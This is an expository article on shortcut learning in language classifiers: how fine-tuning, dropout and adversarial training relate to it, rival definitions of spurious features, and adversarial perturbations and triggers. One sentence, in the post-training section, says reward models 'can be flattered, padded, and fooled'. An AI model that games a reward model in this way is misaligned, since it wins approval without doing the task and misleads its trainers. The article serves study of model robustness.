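# Shortcut learning in language models, and whether fine-tuning, dropout and adversarial training prevent it

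## How text models are trained and tested

Shortcut learning is a machine-learning model's tendency to base its predictions on features that correlate with the right answer in its training data but are not what the task is about. A model that judges whether two sentences contradict each other may rely on the word "never", and a model that identifies fake news may rely on the length of the article. Such a model scores well on ordinary tests but fails on data where the correlation no longer holds. The problem also occurs outside text. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, describes medical models that depended on hospital identifiers and image classifiers that depended on photographers' tags.

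Judging whether several common training techniques prevent shortcut learning takes some knowledge of how training works. The example throughout is a classifier that labels news articles real or fake. A 2020 study of three such techniques also used this kind of classifier.

### The training objective

The classifier's input is the text of an article. The label is the correct answer, real or fake, which people have attached to every article in the training data. A feature is any property of the text that could affect the prediction, such as a claim that contradicts the public record, an angry tone, or the number of words. Nobody has to list the features in advance. The classifier is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training.

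For each article the network outputs a probability for "real" and one for "fake". The loss is a number that measures how bad that output was, usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. It is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

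Here $x_i$ is the *i*-th of $N$ training articles, $y_i$ is its label, $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $\ell$ is the loss. This is usually called empirical risk minimisation, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) describe as the standard training procedure in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. In practice, the training program takes a small batch of articles, calculates which way to move each parameter to lower the loss on that batch, moves them all slightly, and repeats.

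The formula contains articles and labels and nothing about why an article is fake. Anything in the text that helps to guess the label will therefore lower the average. Suppose that long articles in the training data are mostly real and short ones mostly fake, so that length points to the right label 94 times in 100. A model that gives both labels a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. A model that only counts words, and gives 0.94 to whichever label the length suggests, has an average loss of about 0.23:

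$$0.94 \times (-\ln 0.94) + 0.06 \times (-\ln 0.06) \approx 0.23$$

The model has cut its loss by two thirds without using any of the claims in the articles. Length is an unintended feature (many papers say "spurious feature") because the designers wanted the prediction to depend on whether the claims are true. The six articles in a hundred where length predicts the wrong label are minority examples. A model can reduce the remaining loss by checking claims or by memorising those six articles, and the formula rewards both equally.

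### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Hardly anyone now trains a text classifier from scratch. The usual method starts with a language model, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words.) In pre-training, the model makes this prediction repeatedly over an enormous body of text. This requires no human labels because the text already contains the right answers. The model learns grammar, word meanings and many facts from this training.

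BERT, a Google model described in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), is trained slightly differently. Its pre-training hides 15% of the tokens, and the network predicts them from the words on both sides. It was trained on 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, and its smaller version has 110 million parameters. Recent models are much larger. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. BERT and its relatives still matter here despite their size, because *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the subject, concentrates on models with under a billion parameters.

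Fine-tuning turns the pre-trained model into a classifier. Devlin and colleagues add one new output layer, which has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights for two labels and the smaller BERT. They then train on labelled examples with the same kind of average loss as before, updating every parameter in the network, old and new. Fine-tuning takes little computation. Three passes over the data were enough for their main set of language tasks, and they report that any result in the paper can be reproduced in an hour or less on one of Google's AI processors.

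The alternative to full fine-tuning is to freeze the pre-trained layers, leaving their parameters unchanged, and train only the new layers added on top. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Truth over Tricks* when they built misinformation detectors from BERT and from DeBERTa, a later model of the same type. The frozen layers compute the same features after training as before, so the new layers can only combine them in new ways, whereas full fine-tuning can change the features themselves. "Fine-tuning" on its own usually means full fine-tuning.

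Current chat models need no classification layer. A user can paste in an article, ask whether it is real, and read the answer. A model fresh from pre-training would merely continue the text, so developers put it through further stages, known together as post-training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the subject, distinguishes three of them:

- Supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning, trains the model to imitate good responses to instructions.
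- Preference tuning uses pairs of answers and a record of which one people preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict those preferences, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and, as *Large Language Models* (2026) explains, trains on the preferred and rejected answers directly.
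- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code.

The RLHF recipe became well known through *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The order of the stages varies. Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, while *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports using reinforcement learning before DPO. The leading companies still use human preferences in training. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card* mentions hired workers who select preferred outputs.

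Reward models can learn shortcuts too, because they are trained to predict human choices and can pick up on anything that correlates with those choices. *What Broke & Why* warns that such models "can be flattered, padded, and fooled".

### Dropout and adversarial training

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced dropout, which randomly switches off some of the hidden units, the small computing elements between input and output, each time a training example passes through the network. In the original version, each hidden unit had a one-in-two chance of being switched off. This prevents units from depending on particular other units being present, which is meant to reduce overfitting (doing well on the training examples and worse on new ones). At test time all the units are active, and their outgoing weights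 are scaled down to compensate.

Adversarial training trains a model on both unaltered inputs and inputs altered to make it err. At each step, the training program searches for the small change, within a fixed size limit, that raises the loss most, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed input. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulates this as a maximisation nested inside a minimisation. A word cannot change by a tiny amount, so *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) applies the change to the word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in the network.

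### Natural language inference

Much of the research on shortcuts in text uses a different task from fake-news detection. In natural language inference (NLI) the model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to say how the hypothesis stands to the premise. There are three possible labels. These examples come from the dataset that Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, published:

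| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11 | The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11. | Entailment: true if the premise is |
| I am a lacto-vegetarian. | I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy. | Neutral: the premise leaves it open |
| someone else noticed it […] it was really funny | No one noticed and it wasn't funny at all. | Contradiction: false if the premise is true |

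The dataset, called MultiNLI or MNLI, holds 433,000 pairs. Williams and colleagues took the premises from ten kinds of English, including government reports, fiction and telephone calls. For each premise, a paid worker wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The easiest way to write something definitely incorrect is often to add "no" or "not", as in the last row of the table. Sagawa and colleagues measured the resulting imbalance and found that only 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs in their training set were entailments containing "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing".

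Adversarial NLI, or ANLI (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), is a harder collection. People saw a short passage and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis that they hoped a trained model would get wrong. Other people checked that the label was right. There were three rounds, each against a stronger model, and the test sets contain only verified errors. A BERT model that scored 86.7% on MNLI scored 0% on the first round, because that test set consisted of its own mistakes. It scored about 29% on the other two rounds, which were written against different models. Guessing would score about 33%, so the weaknesses were not specific to one model. The scores can't be used to identify those weaknesses, because the writers could use any trick that worked.

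### Tests that repeat the training data's patterns, and tests that break them

Researchers usually test a classifier by setting aside a random part of the labelled data before training and measuring accuracy on that part, which is called in-distribution accuracy. Du and colleagues write the assumption behind this as $P_{train}(X,Y) = P_{test}(X,Y)$, which means that inputs and labels go together in the test data just as they did in training. In-distribution accuracy therefore can't show whether a model relies on a shortcut. If length points to the right label 94 times in 100 in the training articles, it will do so in the test articles as well, and a model that only counts words will score about 94%.

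A shifted test weakens, removes or reverses the correlation between the unintended feature and the label. Wan and colleagues made such tests for fake-news detectors. In one setting, they sorted articles and posts by sentiment and selected training data in which false items were mostly negative and true ones mostly positive, then reversed this pairing in the test data. On Pheme, a collection of rumours, the DeBERTa detector's accuracy was 89.7% after training on a random sample and 31.0% after training on a skewed sample of the same size. On Politifact, accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 85.0%, and on Gossipcop it rose. Judging by the percentages, the test sets appear to contain only a few dozen items, so the small differences may be noise, but the drop on Pheme is hard to attribute to chance.

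A shifted test in this sense has to target a particular shortcut, as HANS, an NLI test set built around word overlap, does. Unfamiliar material alone is not enough. Half of the genres in MNLI appear only in the test data, and the larger BERT model scored 86.7% on the familiar genres and 85.9% on the unfamiliar ones. These scores suggest that the model handles new genres well, but they are much weaker evidence that it doesn't use negation as a shortcut, because workers wrote all the hypotheses to much the same instructions and presumably had the same habits across genres.

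Worst-group accuracy gets at the same problem without new data. The evaluator splits the test set into groups, one for each combination of label and unintended feature, computes the accuracy in each, and reports the lowest. Here are invented results for 1,000 news articles:

| Group | Articles | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, long | 480 | 478 | 99.6% |
| Fake, short | 460 | 458 | 99.6% |
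| Real, short | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Fake, long | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The classifier's average accuracy is 95%, but its worst-group accuracy is 5%. Making a fake story long is enough to get it past the classifier. On a test set with equal numbers of articles in all four groups, the same model's accuracy would be 66%.

Real models come close to these figures. Sagawa and colleagues trained an image model to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which waterbirds mostly appeared against water. When they stopped training early, the model had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. Longer training raised worst-group accuracy to 60.0%. A BERT model on MNLI, with groups formed by label and negation, had a smaller but still large gap between its average accuracy (82.5%) and its worst-group accuracy (65.7%). To measure worst-group accuracy,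 researchers must already suspect a feature so that they can form the groups. The group that matters most also tends to be small, which makes its accuracy the least certain.

The BERT model in that experiment was fine-tuned with dropout and still had the gap. The experiment covered only one dataset and did not include adversarial training, so it leaves largely open whether techniques that improve general accuracy or resist attacks also stop a model from using unintended features.

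## What makes a feature a shortcut

To find out whether a technique stops a model from using unintended features, researchers first have to say which features those are, and they do not agree on how. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. Easy examples, such as photographers' tags in images, do little to separate the competing definitions. These four cases are harder:

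- the word "not" in an NLI hypothesis, which often goes with contradiction in the training data
- a director's name in a film review, when the task is to say whether the review is positive or negative
- a written score such as "3/10" in the same kind of review
- the length of a news article, when the task is to tell real news from fake

### Passing one test and failing another

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sort decision rules, or ways of getting from an input to an answer, by the data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training data, and others overfit. A shortcut does well on the training data and on an ordinary test but fails on a test with shifted data, while the intended solution does well on all three.

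One example of a shortcut comes from a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance when the positions changed, so it had learned position. Classifying by shape would also have worked on the images with the original layout, and so would counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Detecting a network that counts pixels requires a test that varies the size of the shapes, because moving them does not change the count.

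Whether a feature counts as a shortcut therefore depends on which shifted test someone runs. A model that treats "Spielberg" as a sign of a good review will fail on bad reviews of Spielberg films, and a model that counts words will fail on long fake articles. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds "not" will fail too, but one that reads "not" together with the premise will pass, so the same word can be part of a shortcut or part of the intended solution. The written score is harder to classify because it works on any new reviews that use the same scale but is useless on reviews without scores.

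Two shifted tests for the same feature can also give different results. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a model closely related to BERT, on MNLI and tested it on pairs whose hypothesis reuses the premise's words without following from it. Accuracy was 56.2% on such pairs from HANS and 93.6% on those from MNLI. The HANS pairs also require grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than a word-overlap shortcut.

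A shift can also make a good feature look bad. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) looked for shortcuts by comparing which words mattered to a model on different datasets. They noticed that this comparison would also pick out "ambitious" in film reviews and "delicious" in restaurant reviews. Both words express an opinion, but each is rare in the other kind of review.

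### No single word should give away the label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a definition that doesn't require testing on shifted data. They argue that in a language-understanding task, no feature should carry information about the label by itself. If $x_i$ stands for the presence of a word and $y$ for the label, then $p(y \mid x_i)$ should be the same for every label. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems, and they count every correlation between a simple feature and a label as spurious.

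This applies even to "amazing" in a film review. They argue that a competent reader does not decide on one word alone, because negation, sarcasm or metaphor can reverse the effect of any word. They concede that using "amazing" makes sense for classifying reviews accurately, but it is a distraction if the goal is a machine that understands how people express sentiment.

The definition comes with a statistical test. Let $n$ be the number of times a word occurs, $\hat{p}$ the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and $p_0$ the share one would expect if the word carried no information:

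$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Suppose that "not" occurs in 900 hypotheses and that 450 of them are contradictions (the counts are invented). With three equally common labels, $p_0$ is 1/3, so

$$z = \frac{0.5 - 0.333}{\sqrt{0.333 \times 0.667 / 900}} \approx 10.6$$

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, another NLI dataset, with a significance level of 0.01 and a correction for testing all 28,000 words in its vocabulary. The resulting threshold is a *z* of about 5, and "not" scores 10.6. A word that occurs nine times, six of them in contradictions, has a stronger correlation but a *z* of only 2.1, because chance could easily produce it. A word that occurs 90,000 times, 35% of them in contradictions, also scores 10.6. The test measures how sure one can be that a correlation exists, not how much a model could gain by using it. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the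 highest scores for the neutral label.

Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Less Learn Shortcut*, start from the same assumption but use a cruder cut-off. In question matching, they count a word as biased if it occurs at least three times and at least 80% of its occurrences have the same label. If the two labels are equally common, a word that occurs exactly three times meets that condition by chance one time in four.

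More data does not remove the correlations. Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer as someone who discards a fraction $r$ of the examples in which a word appears with the "wrong" one of two labels. The word then appears with the other label $1/(2-r)$ of the time, which is 67% if the writer discards half. Collecting more data from the same writers leaves this rate at 67% and only makes the correlation easier to detect.

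Under this definition, "not", the director's name and "3/10" are all spurious as soon as the test detects a correlation. Length is spurious too if it counts as a simple feature, and Gardner and colleagues admit that the choice of what to count is somewhat arbitrary. They also make an exception for a pattern in a study of which word a prepositional phrase belongs to. There, "of" after "have" almost always pointed to the same answer, but they did not call this an artifact because English grammar nearly dictates it. A written score might deserve the same exception, but deciding that requires knowing what the score means, which the statistic can't show.

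The test also applies to the dataset, not the model. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) found that the odds of contradiction in MNLI were ten times as high when the premise contained "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contained "never" or "no". Further checks did not confirm that BERT or RoBERTa used this pattern.

### Predictions that should not change

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the problem by what happens when one thing about the input changes. An analyst names a property $Z$ that should not affect the prediction. $X(z)$ is the text as it would have been if $Z$ had had the value $z$ and everything else had stayed fixed. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

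$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for any two values $z$ and $z'$ (strictly, except in cases with probability zero). In their film example, replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" changes the rating that a model predicts, so the model is not invariant to genre. A director's name works in the same way.

Length is less straightforward because it is hard to change length alone. Repeating a paragraph makes an article longer without making its claims any truer, but so does adding named sources and dates, which may be real evidence. Veitch and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a model predicts how many readers found a product review helpful and the analyst doesn't want the predictions to depend on the review's sentiment. Enthusiastic customers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which really are more helpful. A model that is invariant to sentiment then has to ignore useful information.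 Veitch and colleagues reserve the term "purely spurious" for associations where invariance doesn't have this effect.

It might seem that a word that carries no information about the label is one that a model can safely ignore, and the reverse. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows with a toy grammar that neither follows. Suppose that reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative. "Pizza" is then informative. Yet changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" leaves the sentiment as it was, and a good model's prediction should stay the same. Now take a dataset with these four phrases in equal numbers:

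| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Without negation | is great | is disappointing |
| With negation | isn't disappointing | isn't great |

Half of the phrases with "isn't" are positive, and so are half of those with "great". No word predicts the label on its own, so the dataset meets Gardner and colleagues' condition exactly. But removing the negation always flips the sentiment, so a model that ignored negation would be wrong half the time.

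Eisenstein also points out that this perfect balance is very unlikely in real text. If negation is even slightly rarer than plain statement, at least one of the words becomes informative, even if the writers are unbiased. Trying to restore the balance may not help. As Joshi and colleagues report, *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that making one feature uninformative can skew the labels that go with others. Eisenstein advises concentrating on features that are informative in the data but could be changed without changing the correct label, such as "pizza" and the names of actors and directors.

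### Features that are irrelevant and features that are necessary

Joshi and colleagues think that the word "spurious" covers two different problems. They separate them with a pair of probabilities, both of which concern the correct label and not the model's prediction. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label:

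$$PN = P(\text{label changes if } x_i \text{ is replaced} \mid x_i \text{ present, label } y)$$

$$PS = P(\text{label becomes } y \text{ if } x_i \text{ is added} \mid x_i \text{ absent, label not } y)$$

Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as $1 - PS$, where PS is its probability of sufficiency. A director's name is irrelevant because its PS and its probability of necessity (PN) are both about zero. They class "not" as necessary but not sufficient, with a high PN and a low PS. In one of their examples, the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". Removing "not" would remove the contradiction, but adding "not" to a hypothesis that the premise leaves open usually leaves it open.

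The probabilities are averages, so individual sentences can differ. If the premise is that a woman was happy and the hypothesis is that she angrily said "This will not work!", removing "not" doesn't change the label. Joshi and colleagues admit that their definition is strict, since context can alter the effect of almost any feature and so make it slightly spurious. In practice they would accept a feature with a high PS as non-spurious. Estimating either probability is laborious, because a person has to check the correct label of every altered example.

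This distinction affects how an evaluator can test for reliance on a feature. To test for reliance on a director's name, the evaluator can swap the name and see whether the prediction changes. The same test on "not" would penalise a model for being right, because replacing that word can change the correct answer. The evaluator has to keep "not" and change the words around it, which introduces new features and the kind of ambiguity that affects HANS.

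### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies the four definitions to the hard cases.

| Feature | Geirhos and colleagues | Gardner and colleagues | Veitch and colleagues | Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" in a hypothesis | Shortcut if the model goes by it alone | Spurious | Depends on what "changing" it means | Spurious but necessary |
| Director's name | Shortcut | Spurious | Prediction should not change | Spurious and irrelevant |
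| "3/10" in a review | Depends on the shifted test | Spurious, unless exempt | Depends on what the analyst varies | Not spurious if the score sets the label |
| Length of an article | Shortcut if the link breaks | Spurious, if length counts as a simple feature | Prediction should not change if only padding is added | Irrelevant, apart from added evidence |

They agree about the director's name, but their dispute over "not" is partly about what it means to change a word. Joshi and colleagues delete it from a finished sentence, which often changes the correct label, and they conclude that invariance is the wrong goal. Veitch and colleagues used negation in MNLI as their $Z$, treating it as a sign of whether the writer, who had already been given the label, intended to use negation. On that reading, changing the word means replacing "The differential will not grow" with another contradiction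 that has no negation word, such as "The differential will shrink", and a good model should give both the same label. The two positions are compatible, but a test based on one will give different results from a test based on the other.

Ravuru and Srivastava take a third view, calling negation "logically independent" of the relation between the sentences, whereas sentiment words are what a sentiment task measures. They are right in the sense that nobody can tell the correct label from "not" without the premise. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds that negation is associated with contradiction in text written by paid workers but not in text written under more natural conditions. The word "not" can still be necessary in a particular pair. The shortcut is inferring "contradiction" directly from "not", and a model can stop doing that while still using the word.

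The disagreement over "3/10" is real, and it depends on where the label came from. *Thumbs up?*, a 2002 paper on classifying film reviews, selected reviews with a star or numerical rating and took the labels from those ratings. If the rating stays in the text, changing "3/10" to "9/10" changes the label by construction. PN and PS are then both close to one, and by Joshi and colleagues' definition the score is about as far from spurious as a feature can be. *Seeing stars*, a 2005 paper, set the task of inferring a reviewer's rating from what the review says, and a score left in the text would supply the answer without that inference.

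### Whether "intended" is only the designer's wish

The same reviews and labels thus support two tasks, and "3/10" is a shortcut in only one of them. One could object that "intended" describes only what somebody wanted, not the data or the model. Geirhos and colleagues partly concede this, writing that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder" and mostly impossible to formalise for complex problems.

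For *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) surveyed 287 papers and recorded the reason or reasons given in each for calling a correlation spurious. Failure to generalise came up in 44% of the papers, irrelevance to the task in 36%, harm in 28%, and difference from how a human would decide in 18%. Only 4% used a causal definition.

Bell and Wang show that defining shortcuts by whether they generalise still depends on researchers' intentions. No model can generalise to every possible dataset, because every correlation fails in some dataset. Researchers therefore have to choose which datasets should count, and they rarely state their choice in their papers.

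Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task the designer has in mind. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* illustrates this with the waterbird photographs. The background is spurious if the task is to classify birds by their features, but if the task is to classify them by habitat, the background is relevant and the birds' features are spurious. The training images and labels could be identical in both cases, so they can't be used to determine which feature is spurious. Veitch and colleagues likewise leave it to the analyst to judge which dependencies are spurious, and Eisenstein argues that no meaningful definition is possible without knowledge of the task.

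This reply seems right, and it makes "intended" less arbitrary than it sounds. The designer chooses the question but has no say in which features bear on the answer. If the question is whether an article's claims are true, for example, padding the article does not make them truer. A shortcut can then be defined as a decision rule that works on data like the training data because of a spurious correlation, and fails when that correlation changes. The designer's choice of question determines which correlations are spurious, but an experimenter can test whether a model relies on one by changing the feature, holding the rest fixed, and measuring how much the prediction changes.

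The objection still partly holds when nobody has stated the task precisely. Bell and Wang observe that researchers typically investigate spuriousness only after a test has exposed a failure. A developer who waits until then to decide which features the model was supposed to use can excuse almost any result. Writing down the intended features and the relevant shifts before testing prevents most of this, but it doesn't settle whose intentions count. Bell and Wang mention a proposal to have parties with different interests, including the intended users, define the tests.

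## How shortcuts differ from adversarial perturbations

Researchers developed adversarial training for a different problem from shortcut learning. An attacker can often make an accurate model err by changing an input so slightly that a person would still give it the same label. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, treat both problems as failures of robustness. They define robustness as accuracy on test data distributed differently from the training data, whether because someone altered the inputs or because the data changed naturally. Because the same term covers both problems, readers may assume that a defence against one also works against the other.

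### Changes that keep the label

Let $f$ be a model, $x$ an input that it classifies correctly, $y$ the correct label, and $A(x)$ the set of altered versions of $x$ that the attacker may use. An adversarial perturbation turns $x$ into an $x'$ for which

$$x' \in A(x), \qquad f(x) = y, \qquad f(x') \neq y,$$

and $y$ is still the correct label of $x'$. For images, $A(x)$ usually contains every image within some small distance $\varepsilon$ of the original:

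$$A(x) = \{x' : \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon\}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, nobody can see the difference, so the correct label stays the same automatically.

"Small" is harder to define for text, because a careful reader can notice any edit and a single word can change the meaning. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the example of comparing someone to a winter's day rather than a summer's day. They propose four kinds of constraint instead, which an attack can combine: the edit should preserve the meaning, keep the grammar correct, change few characters, and not look like tampering. An edit that preserves the meaning usually preserves the label, but if the task is to tell modern from early modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" changes the correct label.

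In practice, researchers define $A(x)$ by rules that a program can check. *SAFER* (2020) allows an attacker to replace at most $R$ words, each with an entry from a table of synonyms. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) sets no limit on the number of replacements but takes them from each word's eight nearest neighbours, using word vectors that keep antonyms far apart. A language model then rules out swaps that make the text much less probable. These sets are very large because the choices multiply. If 50 words in a review have three alternatives each, the review has $4^{50}$, or about $10^{30}$, allowed versions. The median for the film reviews in the 2019 paper's dataset was $10^{31}$.

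Such rules do not guarantee that the label survives. Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near neighbours until the prediction changes. In one review it turned "riveting" into "baffling" and a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, which was arguably the right label for the edited review. When the researchers tightened the limits until human judges agreed, on average, that the edits preserved the meaning, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

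A larger study supports the same conclusion. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people reviews altered by nine attacks. The participants labelled 72% of the altered reviews correctly, compared with 89% of unaltered reviews. For two of the attacks the figure was 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Published success rates for attacks on text therefore include some cases in which the attack changed the correct answer.

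### The two failures side by side

| | Shortcut | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| What produces the failing input | Usually ordinary data in which the correlation is missing or reversed | Someone searching for a change that makes the model err |
| Is the input built against one model? | No, and any model that learned the same rule will fail on it | Usually, though it often fools other models too |
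| Does the model err on unaltered text? | Yes, especially on minority examples | Not necessarily |
| Where the correlation comes from | The world, or the way people collected and labelled the data | Sometimes a fragile pattern in the data, sometimes no correlation at all |
| Which test reveals the fault | A shifted test or worst-group accuracy | An attack that searches $A(x)$ |

The third row matters most for a model in everyday use. A shortcut causes errors even when nobody is trying to deceive the model, whereas a classifier whose only weakness is adversarial perturbation may work well until someone attacks it.

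A test called adversarial may not measure vulnerability to adversarial perturbations. Annotators for Adversarial NLI (ANLI) tried to fool a model by writing new hypotheses rather than altering existing ones, so its items are not adversarial perturbations. Wang, Wang and Yang cite HANS as an example of an adversarial attack, although it targets the word-overlap shortcut rather than a particular model.

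### Robust and non-robust features

It is puzzling that an input built against one model often fools others, since separately trained models have different parameters. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain this by arguing that models learn similar features from similar data, and that a tiny change can reverse some of those features. They define a feature as a function $\phi$ that assigns a number to each input, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. The labels are $+1$ and $-1$. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, which means that for some $\rho > 0$

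$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot \phi(x)\,\right] \ge \rho$$

It is robust if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every input, so that for some $\gamma > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{x' \in A(x)} y \cdot \phi(x')\,\right] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose that every review contains either "film" or "movie", and that 60% of positive reviews say "film" while 60% of negative ones say "movie". If $\phi$ is $+1$ for "film" and $-1$ for "movie", its usefulness is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. An attacker who may swap synonyms can always choose the misleading word, so the average under attack is $-1$ and the feature is non-robust. In the earlier news example, length points to the right label 94 times in 100, so its usefulness is $0.94 - 0.06 = 0.88$. Swapping one word for another doesn't change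 the word count, so the usefulness stays at 0.88 under attack, and length is a robust feature here even though it is unintended.

Ilyas and colleagues tested their explanation on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they picked another class, altered the image slightly so that an ordinarily trained network predicted that class, and relabelled the image as that class. A photograph labelled "cat" might still look like a dog to a person. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. It scored 63.3% when they had picked the new classes at random and 43.7% when they had followed a fixed rule. A network trained on the original images scored 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%.

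The 43.7% result, from the fixed rule, is the stronger evidence. With random classes, some information about visible objects can leak into the altered images and help the new network slightly. With a fixed rule, the rule might label every dog "cat", so a network that learned from the visible dogs would call real dogs cats and lose accuracy. The new network's accuracy must therefore have come from patterns that people can't see.

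The experiment shows that shortcut learning and vulnerability to adversarial perturbations share a cause. A model learns to use invisible patterns and article length because both lower the loss. The problems are still distinct, because whether a small change can reverse a feature is a separate question from whether the designers want the model to use it. The water behind a waterbird is an unintended feature, but a faint change won't remove it because it fills much of the photograph. Invisible patterns help on ordinary test photographs as long as the correlation holds.

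Some adversarial perturbations don't involve such features, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether perturbations found against one image network also changed the outputs of four others, trained the same way from different random starting points. They call a perturbation that leaves the others largely unaffected an adversarial bug, meaning that it exploits a flaw specific to one network's parameters. Very small perturbations were often bugs, while larger ones mostly changed features that the networks shared.

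Perturbations designed not to transfer were also fragile. After random crops, rotations and similar alterations, about 86% of images perturbed this way went back to their original label, compared with under 5% of ordinary adversarial images. A bug doesn't come from a correlation in the data, so removing spurious correlations can't be relied on to fix it.

### One fault without the other

A news classifier might label every article of more than 500 words real and every other article fake. If an attacker can only replace words with single-word synonyms, the word count stays the same, so no prediction changes and the classifier's accuracy under attack equals its ordinary accuracy of, say, 94%. Yet it still labels every fake article of more than 500 words real. If the attacker can add up to 20 words, only the labels of articles with 481 to 500 words can change.

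Suppose a review classifier weighs words of praise and blame, handles negation correctly, and ignores names, scores and length. It skips any word outside its fixed vocabulary. It labels "A dreadful film with one good song" as negative. If someone misspells "dreadful", the only opinion word left is "good", so the prediction becomes positive, although any reader would still take the sentence as negative. The classifier was using the feature its designers intended, so a shifted test that varied directors' names or review lengths would not reveal the weakness. Morris and colleagues describe several real attacks that misspell words in ways that readers easily correct but the model doesn't recognise.

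### Phrases that mislead on any input

Some attacks exploit a shortcut that the model has already learned. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short phrases that push a model towards a chosen answer whatever text they accompany. On SNLI, adding the single word "nobody" to the start of the hypothesis made one model label 99.43% of entailment pairs as contradictions. "Nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradiction in the training data. The word "no", chosen from the data's statistics without a search, cut the model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%.

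Attempts to use a fixed phrase to make models answer "entailment" mostly failed. Wallace and colleagues suspect this is because models associate entailment with words shared between premise and hypothesis, and a single phrase can't supply shared words for every pair.

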